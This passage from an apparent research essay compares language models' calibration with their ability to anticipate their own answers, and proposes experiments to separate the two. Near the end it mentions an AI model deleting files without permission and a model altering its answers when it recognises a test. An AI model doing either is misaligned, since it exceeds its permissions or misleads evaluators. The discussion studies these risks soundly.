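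Finally, the gap could come from the format of the tests or from habits that models acquire in post-training. The Delegate Game gives a model a natural choice, while the Second Chance Game involves an odd request about a missing answer. A model that has learned to accept corrections from users will change more answers than one that has learned to resist them, regardless of how well either can anticipate its own output. Such habits would also help explain why the three models that passed every test come from the same company. If the format is responsible, the gap should disappear when both tests use the same one. A model that changes its answers out of a habit of accepting corrections should do so just as often when the wrong answer is somebody else's.

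The gap may also come from training. Developers who penalize confident errors, or reward a model for admitting that it doesn't know, encourage it to track how sure it is, but ordinary training has no similar reward for predicting what it would say. In that case the gap would be real, but extra training might close it. Binder and colleagues have shown that training can greatly improve some kinds of self-prediction. This explanation is a conjecture, because no experiment seems to have compared otherwise similar models trained with and without such rewards.

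### Why a few models cannot settle the question

An obvious test is whether the models that do well in one game also do well in the other. With a dozen models, this would reveal little, as some made-up numbers illustrate.

Reliability is a measure of how consistent scores are, and one way to estimate it is to give the same models the same test twice and correlate their scores. Low reliability makes two tests look less related than they are:

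observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

If both games measure exactly the same ability and each has a reliability of 0.5, the true correlation of 1 will appear as √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.5, and the games will seem to measure two abilities that are only partly related.

Bates and colleagues point out that inconsistent scores also create false dissociations. If scores on the two tests follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5, a third of the models will be above average on one test and below average on the other. With 12 models, that is about four, or two in each direction, which would look like a double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (Juola and Plunkett, 2022) reports apparent double dissociations in a neural network with a single mechanism and attributes them to the tails of the bell curve that describes its performance.

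The small number of models is a problem too. Suppose scores for the two abilities correlate at 0.3 across 12 models. The 95 percent interval for the true correlation runs from about −0.33 to 0.75, so the abilities could be somewhat opposed or closely related. Even with 80 models, the interval would run from 0.09 to 0.49.

This calculation treats the models as independent, which they aren't. Ackerman's 12 entries in the strict tests cover 10 distinct models from six companies, because two Gemini models each appear twice. If models from the same company were so alike that each company amounted to a single data point, the interval would run from −0.68 to 0.89.

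Counting which tests each model passed adds to the problem, because a model that narrowly passes one test and narrowly fails another may have done almost equally well on both. Davies cites a proposal to count a dissociation only if the difference between a patient's two scores is itself statistically significant.

How large a gap must be to count as unusual also depends on how strongly the tests normally correlate. If two tests have a correlation of 0.9, only about one model in 40 will have scores that differ by a standard deviation or more. At a correlation of 0.2, about 43 percent of models will. Bates and colleagues examined four pairs of tests in two large groups of patients, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.84. They note that the overall severity of an injury tends to shift a patient's scores in the same direction, and a language model's general capability probably has the same effect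 on its scores.

### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would compare the two abilities within each model over several hundred questions, so that the conclusion would not depend on the number of models. Researchers would write new multiple-choice questions, ask each one many times to record the model's usual answer, and measure the token probabilities. In separate conversations, the model would decide whether to delegate each question, predict its answer, and avoid that answer.

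To make the tasks similar in difficulty, the model could reply to all of them with 1 or 2. In the naming and avoiding tasks, the prompt defines 1 as A or D and 2 as B or C. Suppose the model's usual answer is A. In the naming task, it must choose the pair that contains the answer it would give, so the correct reply is 1. In the avoiding task, it is told that its earlier answer was wrong and must choose the pair without that answer, so the correct reply is 2. In the delegating task, one number means answering and the other means passing the question to a teammate.

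The meanings of 1 and 2 would change at random from question to question, so the model could not succeed just by starting to answer. Researchers could also set the teammate's accuracy so that delegating was the better choice on half the questions. Guessing would then score 50 percent on all three tasks. With 400 questions, a gap of ten percentage points between two tasks would be unlikely to arise by chance.

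The avoiding task would also need a version with the earlier answer visible, to identify failures of control.

A further control would be to call another model's answer wrong in the prompt. This works best on questions where the two models usually disagree. Suppose the tested model usually answers A and the other usually answers B. If the tested model anticipates its own answer, it should avoid A more often when its own answer is called wrong than when the other model's is. A model that always avoids the most obvious option, or changes its answer whenever the prompt contains the word "wrong", would behave the same way in both cases. The prompt should include some of the other model's past answers, since the tested model might otherwise assume that the other model's answers match its own.

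Singh and colleagues used a similar control to test whether models can detect thoughts that researchers insert into their activations, or only notice that something is unusual. They added trials in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B labeled many of these trials as inserted thoughts when their only options were an inserted thought or no interference. When they could also report interference through the prompt, neither model could reliably distinguish it from an inserted thought. The original test had no such trials, so it could not have revealed this problem.

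The last part of the experiment would alter the model's activations, so researchers would need access to its internals. One intervention would change the model's confidence but not its answer. Kumaran and colleagues have a suitable method. When they pushed Gemma toward high confidence, its confidence in the answer options rose and its confidence in abstaining fell. Researchers would also need to check that the highest-ranked option stayed the same.

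The reverse intervention would change the answer but not the confidence. Researchers could record the model's activations on questions it answers with A and on questions it answers just as confidently with B, then add the average difference to its activations. Ideally, the probabilities of A and B would swap. No published experiment seems to have done this and then tested both abilities.

A change in confidence should affect delegating, and a change in the answer should affect naming and avoiding. This result would show that each task uses the right kind of information, but it would not prove that the mechanisms are separate. A model that used a single list of probabilities for all three tasks would produce the same result, because swapping A and B in the list changes the answer but not the confidence in it.

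Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by adding random noise to different parts of the model. If one signal supports both abilities, noise in that signal may ruin naming but not delegating, because naming a specific answer takes more information. Noise that ruined delegating but not naming would be evidence for separate mechanisms, especially if noise elsewhere in the model had the opposite effect.

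However, one task may simply be less sensitive to interference than the other. *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research* raises this problem for experiments that use magnetic pulses to disrupt people's brain activity. Researchers would therefore have to vary the strength of the noise and look for effects in both directions.

The table summarizes what each explanation predicts.

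| Explanation | Naming compared with delegating | Avoiding the answer | Effect of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate mechanisms | Either may be better | About as good as naming | Can ruin either ability alone |
| One shared signal | Gap narrows when each task needs only one bit | About as good as naming | Does not ruin delegating alone |
| Weak control over output | Little or no gap | Much worse than naming, even when the answer is visible | No clear prediction |
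| Format or training habits | Gap disappears or varies with the wording | Same result whoever's answer is called wrong | No clear prediction |

More than one explanation may be right. A model could have separate mechanisms and weak control over its output, for example.

### How well would people do?

Ackerman expects people to do well in the Second Chance Game, but this is still untested. A related experiment suggests they may find it harder than he thinks.

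In *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2026) tested whether people who know something can act as they would have if they had not known it. Of 1,001 adults, about half played Battleship, in which players search a grid for hidden ships, and the rest played Hangman, in which they guess a hidden word letter by letter. In some games they saw the solution from the start but had to play as if they had not. They were told they would earn a bonus for playing like people who really did not know the solution.

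The pretenders imitated genuine play well in most respects. In Battleship, they took an average of 15.83 guesses, compared with 16.05 in genuine games. In Hangman, they made 2.80 wrong guesses, compared with 1.94 in genuine games, but they made the most wrong guesses on the words that were hardest in genuine games. Like genuine players, they slowed down after a successful guess. Other participants who watched replays could not tell pretend games from genuine ones, and were right 51 percent of the time.

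Pretenders did worse when they had to work out which specific answer would have come to mind. In one test, players continued a half-finished game in which the hidden fruit was _A_A_A. Ninety percent of genuine players guessed B or N, which suggests they were thinking of "banana". Pretenders who knew the word was "banana" did so 78 percent of the time. But when the word was "papaya", only 29 percent of pretenders guessed B or N. Many avoided P, which Mazor and colleagues take as a sign that they knew "papaya" would be hard to guess but did not realize that "banana" would have come to mind first.

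In a pattern resembling the one Ackerman describes in language models, the pretenders could judge how hard the word would be, but many could not anticipate their own answer. The same thing happened with a half-finished word for a body part that could be "hand" or "hair". Three quarters of genuine players chose letters that fitted "hand", but only 39 percent of pretenders did when the word was "hair".

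Mazor and colleagues conclude that people simulate a simplified version of their own minds. Pretend games were more alike than genuine ones, and in Battleship the pretenders exaggerated the normal differences in timing. The researchers consider it unlikely, but can't rule out, that people instead ignored what they knew and played normally. Their main findings held when they excluded the 42 players who mentioned something like this when asked how they had pretended.

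Some language models seem to have a similarly idealized picture of themselves, as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did in the arithmetic problem with a misleading note.

The comparison is limited because the pretenders could see the solution, which may have interfered with imagining not knowing it. A closer comparison would have people retake a multiple-choice test with a marking sheet after they had forgotten their answers. Researchers would exclude any they still remembered. If people also changed only about half as many answers as they should, the models' low scores would not need a special explanation such as the lack of a hippocampus.

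### What each result would mean in practice

People who let a model act on their behalf may want to ask it what it would do, for example whether it would ever delete files without permission. Whether good calibration on factual questions is a reason to trust these predictions depends partly on which explanation is right.

If the two abilities depend on separate mechanisms, good calibration on factual questions is no reason to trust a model's predictions of its own conduct. Developers would have to test those predictions directly. For example, they could collect the cases where a model gave a 1 percent chance that it would delete a file without asking, put the model in those situations and count how often it deleted the file. A model could be perfectly calibrated on trivia and still delete the file in 10 percent of these cases.

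If confidence and anticipation relied on a shared signal, calibration would be somewhat more informative, since a model that assessed its confidence well would have at least part of what it needs to anticipate its answers. Its predictions would be most useful when the question had only a few possible answers, such as whether it would accept or refuse a request. But even a model that perfectly anticipated its multiple-choice answers might not accurately predict its behavior, which may depend on many steps and on events it can't foresee. Binder and colleagues' models mostly failed to predict properties of longer answers.

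If the problem is weak control, a model's predictions about its own behavior may be more reliable than its promises. It might correctly predict that it would repeat a mistake and then repeat it anyway, even when instructed not to. Its warning would then be useful only if something else could act on it, such as software that blocked the action or a person who had to approve it.

If the gap comes from the format of the tests, neither test's scores would be a good guide to how a model behaves elsewhere, and developers should test it in the setting where people will use it. If the gap arises because training rewards only calibration, developers could also reward accurate self-prediction. That might make models' predictions of their own behavior more useful, but a model that can anticipate its answers is also better able to change them when it recognizes a test.
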